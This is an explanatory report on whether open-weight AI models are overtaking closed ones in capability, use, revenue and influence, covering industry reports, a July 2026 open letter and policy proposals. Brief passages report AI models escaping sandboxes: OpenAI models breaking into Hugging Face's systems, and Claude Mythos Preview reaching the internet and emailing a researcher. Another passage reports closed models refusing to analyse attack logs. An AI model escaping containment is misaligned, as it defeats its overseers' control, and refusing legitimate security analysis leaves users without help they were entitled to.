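# Is open-source AI winning? What the reports say about adoption, economic value and strategic effect

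## What open models are, who reports on them, and four meanings of "winning"

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have released such models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and customers pay to send it requests. In 2025 and 2026, foundations, universities, investors and government bodies began publishing reports on how open models are doing against closed ones. Their findings differ, partly because the reports measure different things and use "open" and "winning" in more than one sense.

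### Weights, tokens and inference

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them by training the model, which means repeatedly running text through it, checking how well it predicted what came next, and adjusting the numbers slightly. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by the economists Nagle and Yue (2025). The training text runs to billions or trillions of tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

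The result is a set of files that vary enormously in size. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 0.6 billion weights and fits on a phone. Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a trillion, though it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Running it takes a rack of expensive hardware, so not everyone who can download it can run it.

Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in text, computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Every token takes computing power, so sellers charge by the token. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens that a customer sent to its GPT-5 model and $10 per million that the model returned. Software usually reaches a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a program on someone else's computers. A firm that builds a customer-service assistant on GPT-5 sends text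 to OpenAI and gets text back, without ever having a copy of the model.

The developer of a closed model is its only seller, either directly or through a cloud partner. Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can become an inference provider. Groq, Cerebras and Together AI all run open models that other companies trained, and they compete on speed and price. None of them has to earn back the cost of training, so competition pushes the price down toward the cost of computing, as Nagle and Yue explain. Users can also run the model on their own machines, where nobody outside sees how much they use it, and this affects every estimate of how popular open models are.

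Two companies hold most of the data that researchers have. Hugging Face runs the main site for downloading open models, which hosts more than two million of them according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter runs a marketplace that gives developers one API for hundreds of open and closed models, and publishes rankings of which ones they choose. OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than ten trillion tokens a day when it announced in August that it was joining the payments company Stripe.

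Someone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning continues the training on new material, such as a hospital's records or a firm's contracts. A variant that needs less computing leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The results are called derivative models. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag the parent model, so researchers can trace which model families other developers build on. Researchers have to judge what counts as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes models with five or fewer downloads and copies that somebody has only repackaged to run on a home computer.

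Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Unlike fine-tuning an open model, it doesn't require access to the source model's weights, so developers can distill closed models as well as open ones.

### Open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

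The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sets out different requirements for training data depending on what the law allows. Developers must share data that they are free to share, and say where to get data that is public or on sale. They may withhold data that they cannot legally pass on, such as medical records, if they describe it thoroughly. Some people think this is too lenient and want all training data released. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

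Even the lenient version is demanding. When volunteers tried the definition out on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, all failed, because of missing components or restrictive terms. (The Initiative treats these results as a trial of the definition and does not certify models.)

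Little has changed since. The September edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe required by the Initiative's AI definition. Confusingly, it prints this result beside the ten points of the Initiative's older definition, which covers software and has no data requirement. The check did not cover every release, and fully open-source models do exist, though the famous ones are not among them. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, opens the same edition with the example of a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

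Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, downloads of models with undisclosed data overtook downloads of models that meet the Initiative's definition.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first edition carry a licence that the Initiative approves. A model can carry such a licence even if some of its files are missing, because the licence only covers what people may do with the files they have.

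How much this matters depends on what someone wants the model for. An auditor who has only the final weights cannot repeat the training and will struggle to work out when the model acquired a bias. This is the Open Source Initiative's main complaint about weights-only releases. But a company that wants cheaper inference needs only the weights. Nagle and Yue use the looser sense of "open" because free weights put pressure on prices whether or not anyone has seen the training data.

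The looser sense has mostly prevailed in practice. OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, concluded in July 2026 that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support", and it prefers to rate openness component by component. OpenUK is not neutral, since it partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, one of the models that failed the Initiative's test. But the other reports support its conclusion. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) labels a model "open source" if its weights are public, and Mozilla counts models the same way in a report whose title refers to open source. Figures for "open-source AI" in this literature nearly always cover open-weight models. The term "open model" is safer because it doesn't imply that a model meets the Initiative's definition.

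### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers in early 2023. Someone leaked it within a week, and outside developers improved it so quickly that companies with closed models were alarmed. Meta then released Llama 2 for general use on July 18, 2023. Mistral, a French start-up, followed with two small, efficient models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. By Lambert and Brand's count, more than half of new derivatives at the end of 2023 were built on Mistral's models. Meta regained the lead with Llama 3 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that Chinese developers were still catching up and that many of them began by building on Llama.

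That changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. Investors reacted by selling shares in the chip-maker Nvidia, which had the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba's Qwen family had been gaining ground since the autumn of 2024, and passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, started to publish weights. OpenAI also released two open models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close enough to the best closed models on several benchmarks that officials in Washington debated banning open models, but decided against it.

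### Who publishes the figures

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) examines China's open-model strategy for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) summarises the Linux Foundation's June 2025 review of the economic evidence. The foundation hosts many large open-source software projects.

| Report | Publisher | Date | Data used | Funding or interest |
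|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Mozilla | July 14, 2026; updated September 2026 | Survey of developers by the research firm SlashData; OpenRouter traffic; public benchmarks | Campaigns for open technology |
| Lambert and Brand | Interconnects AI | 2026 | Hugging Face downloads and derivatives for about 1,500 language models; OpenRouter; public benchmarks | Linked to the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models |
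| Longpre and colleagues | Academic researchers and Hugging Face | December 2025 | Hugging Face's download history, June 2020 to August 2025, for 851,000 models | Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face |
| Nagle and Yue | MIT and Georgia Tech | November 18, 2025 | OpenRouter use and prices; public benchmarks | Nagle is advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation |
| Linux Foundation review, summarised by Nagle | Linux Foundation | June 2025 | Existing studies and surveys | Meta, the maker of Llama, commissioned it |
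| OpenUK | OpenUK | July 23, 2026 | GitHub and Hugging Face rankings; literature review; case studies | Promotes open technology; Meta's partner on the Llama 2 launch |
| Stanford HAI | Stanford HAI with DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy | December 16, 2025 | Profiles of four Chinese model families | University institute writing for policymakers |
| Luong | U.S.-China Commission | March 23, 2026 | Hugging Face figures; public benchmarks and prices; Chinese policy documents | Congressional body that studies China as a rival |
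| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z | December 2025 | Records of over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, without the text | OpenRouter sells access to models; a16z invested in OpenRouter |

Most of these publishers want open models to do well. Mozilla announced its first edition with a slogan advising readers to be ["owners, not renters"]().

 

a16z is an investor in OpenRouter as well as a co-author. In *Investing in OpenRouter*, the firm says it led the start-up's funding round, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenRouter nabs $40M in funding for its AI inference API* (2025) names Menlo Ventures as a second lead investor. Nagle and Yue scale up from Menlo's figure for the size of the market to get their preferred estimate of what open models could save buyers.

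An interest in the outcome doesn't make a report's numbers wrong. It is more likely to affect which number goes in the headline and what the report recommends. Nagle and Yue, for example, report that closed models dominate, which an advocate of open models would not want to find, but they go on to argue that buyers are missing large savings.

The people behind two of the reports have a different stake, in how seriously Americans take China. Lambert first gathered his data to argue for the ATOM Project, and that argument is stronger the further ahead Chinese open models are. The U.S.-China Commission answers to Congress, and leaders of both parties choose its members. ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* introduces one member appointed by Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and another appointed by Mike Johnson, a Republican.

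A bigger problem in comparing the reports is that they share sources. Four of the nine use OpenRouter's data. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that Mozilla's July edition drew on the same 100-trillion-token dataset that Aubakirova and colleagues had analysed. Where those two agree about use, Mozilla's edition therefore adds little evidence. Data holders also tend to trust their own data. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models. Longpre and colleagues judged OpenRouter's users and selection of models too limited, and chose Hugging Face downloads as by far the most reliable measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could settle much of this, but they keep most of their usage records private.

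### Four senses of "winning"

Capability is the sense of "winning" that gets the most attention. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and often combine many benchmarks into one index. They state the gap between open and closed models in points, or in the months it takes an open model to match a closed model's score. A single index hides differences between kinds of work. Mozilla sorts work into kinds where open models lead or tie, kinds where the result is contested, and kinds where closed models keep an edge. The category that matches the job matters most to a buyer.

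Use can be measured in several ways, each of which captures something different. Downloads show that someone fetched a model, perhaps only for an automated software test. Tokens show that someone ran it, but only where a marketplace or provider was counting. Derivatives show that developers chose to build on it, and surveys show what developers say they do. These measures can rank the same models differently. Lambert and Brand found Qwen far ahead on downloads, because of its many small models, and DeepSeek ahead on OpenRouter.

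Money can mean what sellers earn or what buyers save, and for open models these amounts can be very different. A company that downloads a free model and runs it well may save a lot of money while the developer earns nothing. If the company instead pays an inference provider to run the model, the provider gets the revenue. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle compares such providers to Red Hat, which built a business on supporting the free Linux operating system. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that open models are worth little, but much stronger evidence that their developers may have trouble paying for the next model.

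The usual explanation for why companies release open models is that they want influence. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert argues that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models, and that many took them up in 2025 to gain influence over the field. Influence covers whose models other people build on, whose methods become standard, and which countries come to depend on which suppliers. It is the hardest of the four meanings of winning to measure. Luong gives the example of mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each token. DeepSeek did not invent it, but R1 helped make it standard in large open models. Luong thinks American companies could keep their lead in capability and still lose the users, and with them the power to set technical standards.

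Open models can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. In Mozilla's September figures, the four highest-scoring models are all closed, but eight of the ten most used on OpenRouter are open.

Seven of those eight are also Chinese, which is why people often confuse two separate contests, open models against closed ones and China against the United States. The same figure can be evidence in both. But if developers switched from Qwen to OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, China's share of use would fall without reducing the share held by open models.

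## The case that open models are winning and should go on being released

People who think open models are winning are not much troubled that closed ones hold the top four places in Mozilla's capability ranking. They expect most buyers to accept a model slightly below the best if it costs much less and nobody can take it away. Mozilla's January 2026 essay *Owners, not renters* compares building on a closed model to renting a home, because the provider can change the terms at any time and the business has to accept them, whereas a business that has downloaded a model's weights keeps them.

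### How the argument runs

The case for open models starts with capability. Advocates only need open models to be good enough for most of the work that people pay for, even if closed models are better. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a broad index. Its developer survey offers some indirect support, since 17% of respondents said poor performance makes open models hard to use, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure.

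Companies competing to host the same open weights push prices down. Business Standard (2026) reported Mozilla's finding that the price of GPT-4-quality output fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which cut prices in 2024 and forced the rest of the market to respond. If Mozilla is right, open models save money even for people who never use them.

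But competing hosts do not always serve the same model equally well. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts of six open models and found that the more expensive ones were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality. One host's copy of a model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, so a buyer who picks the cheapest host has to test it. DeepSeek raised its list prices in August 2026, charging between 2.3 and 4.6 times as much for output as before. The increase is a useful test of whether competition between hosts works as advocates think. If it does, other companies should be able to offer DeepSeek's own model for less than DeepSeek charges.

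Open weights also give customers an alternative when a supplier's model refuses a task. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), so it used open models that it could run itself. Customers can also keep confidential data on their own machines, or change hosts without changing models. Bob Young, the founder of Red Hat, made a similar point about his Linux business when he said, "What we really sell to our customers is control," in a conversation retold in *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

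Finally, people who adopt an open model write tools for it and publish variants, which make it more useful and so attract more users. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied this process on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. Applications there depend on some members training models, others writing the software to run them, and others testing the results. Often, one of these steps is missing. For example, one member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and a new training method, but not the smaller versions that would have let more people run the model.

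Mozilla is frank about such problems. Krikorian introduces the September edition by writing that "a case that hides its weak points is an advertisement". The January essay says that closed systems are winning for now because they are easier to use. A developer can get a prototype running in minutes with one call to a closed API, which comes with hosting, monitoring and billing. The open equivalents are scattered across dozens of projects that don't fit together well. In the July survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Larger companies were hardly more likely than small ones to get an open model into production, which Mozilla and its survey firm take as a sign that the obstacle is a lack of tools, not of money. Mozilla has an interest in this diagnosis, because its subsidiary Mozilla.ai is building such tools,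 but the survey answers about performance also support it.

### "We have no moat"

The belief that outside developers would overtake the closed companies is older than nearly all the models now in use. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group, celebrated the arrival of open models that January in *AI's Linux Moment*. The best-known statement of this belief is a memo that circulated inside Google in early April 2023 and leaked a month later. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer.

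Sernau's argument rested on LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small add-on, which cost about $100 and took less than a day. Add-ons can also be combined, so one person could teach a model to follow instructions and others could then add dialogue or reasoning. A company that retrained a giant model from scratch would lose these improvements. Sernau concluded that small models which thousands of people could improve would overtake large ones which only a few companies could afford. He also concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

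Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it, and its account of how the gap would narrow has not held up well. Moonshot, a company rather than a group of hobbyists, produced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The gap did narrow, but mostly because well-funded companies took what Sernau called "the hard path" and then gave the weights away. Sernau was more accurate about who would benefit, writing that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" because outsiders were building on its architecture and it could put their ideas directly into its products.

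After DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Zemlin (2025), the head of the Linux Foundation, revived the memo's argument in *We Have No Moat*. He pointed out that Hugging Face had an open version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, one day after OpenAI launched it. He admitted that the copy was not yet as good. He also cited a Stanford project that turned an open model into a reasoning model in 26 minutes of training for $30, though somebody else had paid far more to train the original model. Both cases show how quickly people can copy a product or add a skill once a strong base model exists, but they don't explain who will pay for the next base model.

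### The open letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, eight days after the release of Kimi K3, twenty-five companies and organisations responded to Washington's debate about restrictions with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories listed in Nvidia's copy included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Mistral. Four other signatories, Mozilla, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and a16z, had also helped produce the reports on open models that this debate relies on. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

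Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend, but Anthropic never did. By August 3, Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 names, including Amazon, AMD, Intel, SpaceX and Interconnects AI, which publishes Lambert and Brand's figures.

The signatories begin with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet as well as military and scientific systems. They argue that the United States faces a similar choice about AI. They want to judge American leadership by whether AI spreads into every part of the economy, including factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, rather than by who has the best model. Open weights help because organisations can use cheap, specialised models for most tasks and save the most expensive ones for problems that need them.

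The letter does not mention China, although a Chinese model prompted it. This omission weakens the argument. Most of the heavily used open models are Chinese, so spreading open models through American business would, for now, spread a lot of Chinese ones. The signatories could answer that the United States should therefore build better open models, and they do ask the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools. That is a good argument for funding American open models, but a weaker one for the signatories' more urgent request that policymakers avoid "premature restrictions".

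The argument about concentration applies regardless of nationality. If a few closed models handle most AI work, the signatories say, each becomes a single point of failure that attackers can breach or that can fail in ways outsiders can't see. Having only a few suppliers also reduces the pressure to keep prices low. With open weights, companies compete to run and adapt models as well as to develop them, and outside researchers can look for faults.

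Use of open models is also very concentrated, however. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, and the Open Source Initiative worries that their developers' choices become everyone else's defaults. A bias or security flaw in one of these models could spread widely. But the developers can't withdraw copies that people already have or raise the price of running them, so they have less power over their users than closed suppliers do.

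On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer can't recall them and modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, goes further and argues that a closed developer's power to cut people off is worth little, since it only reaches the developer's own customers, and dangerous users "were never customers". This dismisses that power too quickly, because the letter that Mozilla signed lists misuse among the ways closed models can fail, and anyone who misuses a closed model through its API is some company's customer. Krikorian's stronger point is that many developers of strong open models are beyond the US government's reach.

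The open letter's passage on distillation surprised some readers, including the programmer Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to make Kimi K3. The signatories call distillation a widely used and legitimate technique. They want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, rather than sweeping limits on the technique itself. They don't explain how to distinguish legitimate distillation from unlawful extraction, which may be why so many rivals could sign. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI's own warnings about distillation.

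Commercial interest explains much of the support for open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it also benefits when the work is spread over many firms, none of them big enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, says that closed-model companies have a commercial interest as well, because open models threaten their high valuations. He counts academics like himself among the interested parties, since their research depends on models whose internals they can examine.

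### From widely used to winning

Even if every step of the argument is right, it mostly shows that open models are good value today. "Winning" suggests that their position will last, which usage alone can't establish.

Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of use but 4% of revenue. (The Open Source Initiative, citing the same report, gives their share of use as 20%.) Most of the benefit therefore goes to someone other than the companies that have to pay for the next model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) answers the claim that open source only needs patience by looking at who makes the popular models. In late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had six million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for the fully open OLMo 2-7B. Rich companies make the most popular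 models and can stop releasing them or tighten the licence whenever they like.

If a developer stopped releasing new models, users would still have the old weights, unlike customers of a discontinued closed model. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation whose plans depend on fine-tuning another developer's new releases may reach a "dead end" when those releases stop. It can keep training the last version, but it can't rebuild the model with different data or a different design unless the developer also released the materials needed to do so.

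Krikorian's more modest claim avoids much of this difficulty. In a Munich talk reported by MediaPost, he said credible alternatives matter "not because they win the market, but because they change it". His example was Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Most people use something else, but its existence made larger companies take encryption seriously. Falling prices are decent evidence that open models already have this effect. The effect would also fade if open models fell so far behind that nobody could credibly threaten to switch to them.

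### How far the Linux comparison goes

Advocates who expect open models to last most often point to Linux, which beat well-funded commercial rivals and now runs most web servers. When they explain why free software succeeded, they stress how many people worked on it. In Fortune (2026), David Siegel of the investment firm Two Sigma credits thousands of contributors for the success of GCC, a free program that turns human-written code into machine instructions.

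*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains how this works and why it is hard to repeat with model weights. Someone who improves open-source software can submit the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers can merge it into the version everyone uses. Intel and AMD maintain the parts of Linux that support their chips, and other users benefit. Anyone unhappy with a project's direction can take the code and start a separate version, called a fork.

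Nobody can look at a model's billions of weights and see which ones to change, or predict what else a change would affect. Fine-tuning works, but *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) contrasts software, where changes typically flow back to the original project, with released models, which users usually fine-tune for their own purposes without contributing back. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders also can't make a true fork of a model, because training compresses the data and discards information, and the finished weights don't reveal how the model was made. They doubt that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

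Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their own models, and developers switched to them. Competition between companies has improved open models in some of the ways that contributions improve Linux, but it is a much more expensive way to make progress. Artzi points out that open-source software depends mainly on labour that engineers are free to donate, whereas training a model requires hardware and electricity that must be bought.

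Closed developers also learn more from their users. Mozilla's January essay describes how applications generate data that only the platform can use to improve its next model. Tan and colleagues note that when dozens of hosts and private servers run an open model, the equivalent data is scattered among them. They want governments to pay for shared computing and data collection as well as training.

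Defenders of the comparison reply that critics are looking for contributions in the wrong place. Addy Osmani, who co-chairs O'Reilly's AI conference, says almost none of the people he works with are "tinkering with weights", but they constantly rewrite the harness, the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do. Harness code is ordinary software that people can share, merge and fork. One map of open-source AI covers more than 24,600 projects.

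Some improvements also reach the models themselves, though more slowly. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, gives an example from an interview with someone at Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo. Outside researchers had shown that certain rare tokens make models misbehave, partly because the models saw too little of them in training. Nobody sent Ai2 a patch, but the finding led to work that improved its models. The researchers' explanation is much easier to check when a developer has published its training data, as Ai2 does and the makers of the most popular open models do not. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert thinks fully open models are the closer equivalent of Linux.

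The reply about harnesses is right about where people contribute, but it supports open software more than open weights. An open harness can run a closed model. The O'Reilly essay praises the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, which was created by Anthropic, a company that sells closed models. Open weights let developers adapt the model itself to their own purposes. Drew Breunig, a developer quoted in the essay, complains that each new closed model has more of its behaviour built into the weights, where outsiders can't edit it. He has started using the open models GLM and Kimi because, he says, they take direction better inside his own harness, not because of their price.

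## The case that closed models still lead and that the strongest weights should not be released

People who doubt that open models are winning tend to make two claims together. The first is that closed developers lead on the work that matters most, which is the hardest and best-paid. The second is that developers should stop releasing weights above some level of capability, because nobody can take them back after release. Either claim can be true without the other. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, expects closed models to stay ahead but opposes the push to restrict open ones. If open models did catch up, the argument for withholding the strongest weights would become more urgent, because the released weights would be more dangerous.

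### Where closed developers lead

The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. But that average covers very different kinds of work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that open models will not keep up in every area. He also thinks closed models are "more robust and generally useful" than open models with similar scores, as quoted in 4o4-ai's summary of the essay. Developers can prepare a model for a well-known benchmark, but not for every task a business will eventually give it. Lambert wrote on Interconnects in June that many businesses want to switch to open models, but that these models are not yet good enough at unfamiliar tasks.

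Closed developers have also tended to pursue new directions first. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says DeepSeek's V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite of benchmarks. But OpenAI had built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter, and was already working on reasoning models. Its head start was short, as DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, a month after V3.

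Closed models have a much larger lead in revenue, where Mozilla puts open models' share at 4%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months.

Customers of closed models are also paying for integration and support. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, credits Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with 54% of the enterprise coding market. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value within six to twelve months, but thinks customers will stay longer because they have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software. Open models don't come with that integration or support, but another company could package them with both, as Red Hat did with Linux.

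Finally, closed developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. In testing, the model had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet. A researcher found out when the model emailed him, according to Bau (2026), a computer scientist. Anthropic gave access first to technology and security companies so they could prepare their defences. While a developer is holding a model back, comparisons of the models on sale understate its lead. Lambert expects it to become normal for closed developers to offer their best models in their own products before offering them through APIs, partly to save scarce computing power and partly to make distillation harder.

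### Lambert's two growth curves

Lambert's June essay supports the claim that closed models lead, but he doesn't conclude that they will take most of the market. He thinks the open and closed model economies are "operating on different exponentials".

The market for closed models took off first, with coding agents. People who rely on an agent for their work get more done with a better one, so they will keep paying for the best rather than settle for one that is good enough. Lambert says he would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools. Closed developers also design the model, its surrounding software and the system that serves it to work together, which is harder when many companies host the same open model. Lambert expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years, as part of an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing.

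In Lambert's account, the open economy grows more slowly because it depends on AI spreading through ordinary businesses. A company finds an open model that does one job well enough, sets it up, and leaves it in place because replacing it would be expensive. Different firms supply the model, the fine-tuning and the hosting, and competition keeps their prices low. Lambert expects the open economy's total value to "dramatically exceed" that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though many companies will share it.

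Lambert gives no growth rates. A slower exponential can overtake a faster one that started ahead only if the faster one levels off, so the forecast assumes a limit to what people will spend on the best models. That is plausible if, as Lambert says, closed developers are selling to the top end of knowledge work. But he also compares two companies with a whole industry, and both halves of his argument could come true without open models "winning" in the sense most people have in mind. The forecast also depends on someone continuing to pay for new open models. Lambert thinks their developers may run out of money to compete with Claude and GPT, and would then build cheaper models for narrower jobs.

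Even if closed models lead where it matters most, good-enough products often displace better ones, as Linux did on web servers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one customer, Mill chief executive Matt Rogers, who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and says some open models are as good. Closed developers may also be most exposed where they earn the most. Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", but according to 4o4-ai's summary, it also argues that closed developers' revenue is concentrated in coding, one of the areas where open models are closest to parity. If coding agents stop getting noticeably better, customers will have less reason to pay extra. If they keep improving, Lambert's point about people who work with them all day probably holds.

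### Does the frontier decide the race?

Some people think market share doesn't matter, because whoever has the most capable AI at a critical moment will gain a lasting advantage. They reason that AI is doing more and more of the research that produces the next AI, so the developer with the best model can improve fastest, and a lead of a few months could grow. Lockwood quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that this feedback loop might be "only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself. Mowshowitz interprets the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing to mean that the company's core plan is to close this loop, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

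In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is mainly worried about a race between states. He rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he does want to slow frontier development, and his proposals include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If those limits worked, a small lead would be less likely to become decisive.

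Lambert calls claims that this loop will give closed developers an unassailable advantage "overblown". A lead that feeds on itself should grow, but Lambert found, to his surprise, that the closed developers' lead did not grow between mid-2025 and mid-2026, even though they had far more computing power. The gap could still widen over the next year or two, and models that developers keep in-house could hide a gap that is already growing. So far, though, the argument rests on a forecast, without visible evidence to support it.

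Even if the argument is right, it does not count against open weights. Amodei says this danger does not depend on whether an authoritarian state's models are open. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army and security services.

### What Amodei asks for

Amodei's best-known comments on open models are in a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, three days after Nvidia and other companies issued their open letter. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting Washington to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

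Amodei's main concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Open weights matter only to this secondary concern. He thinks they may carry a higher risk than closed models because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

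He asks for three things:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release, while less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

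He wants the tests to establish whether open weights add to the risk. He does not ask for stricter tests for open models, or name a capability level above which developers must keep weights private.

The power to stop a release comes from an earlier proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that independent testers should examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, in Amodei's comparison. The comparison doesn't hold for open weights, because a regulator can ground an aircraft that turns out to be unsafe but can't recall a model that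 thousands of people have already copied. Testers would have to find the danger before release.

### The irreversibility argument

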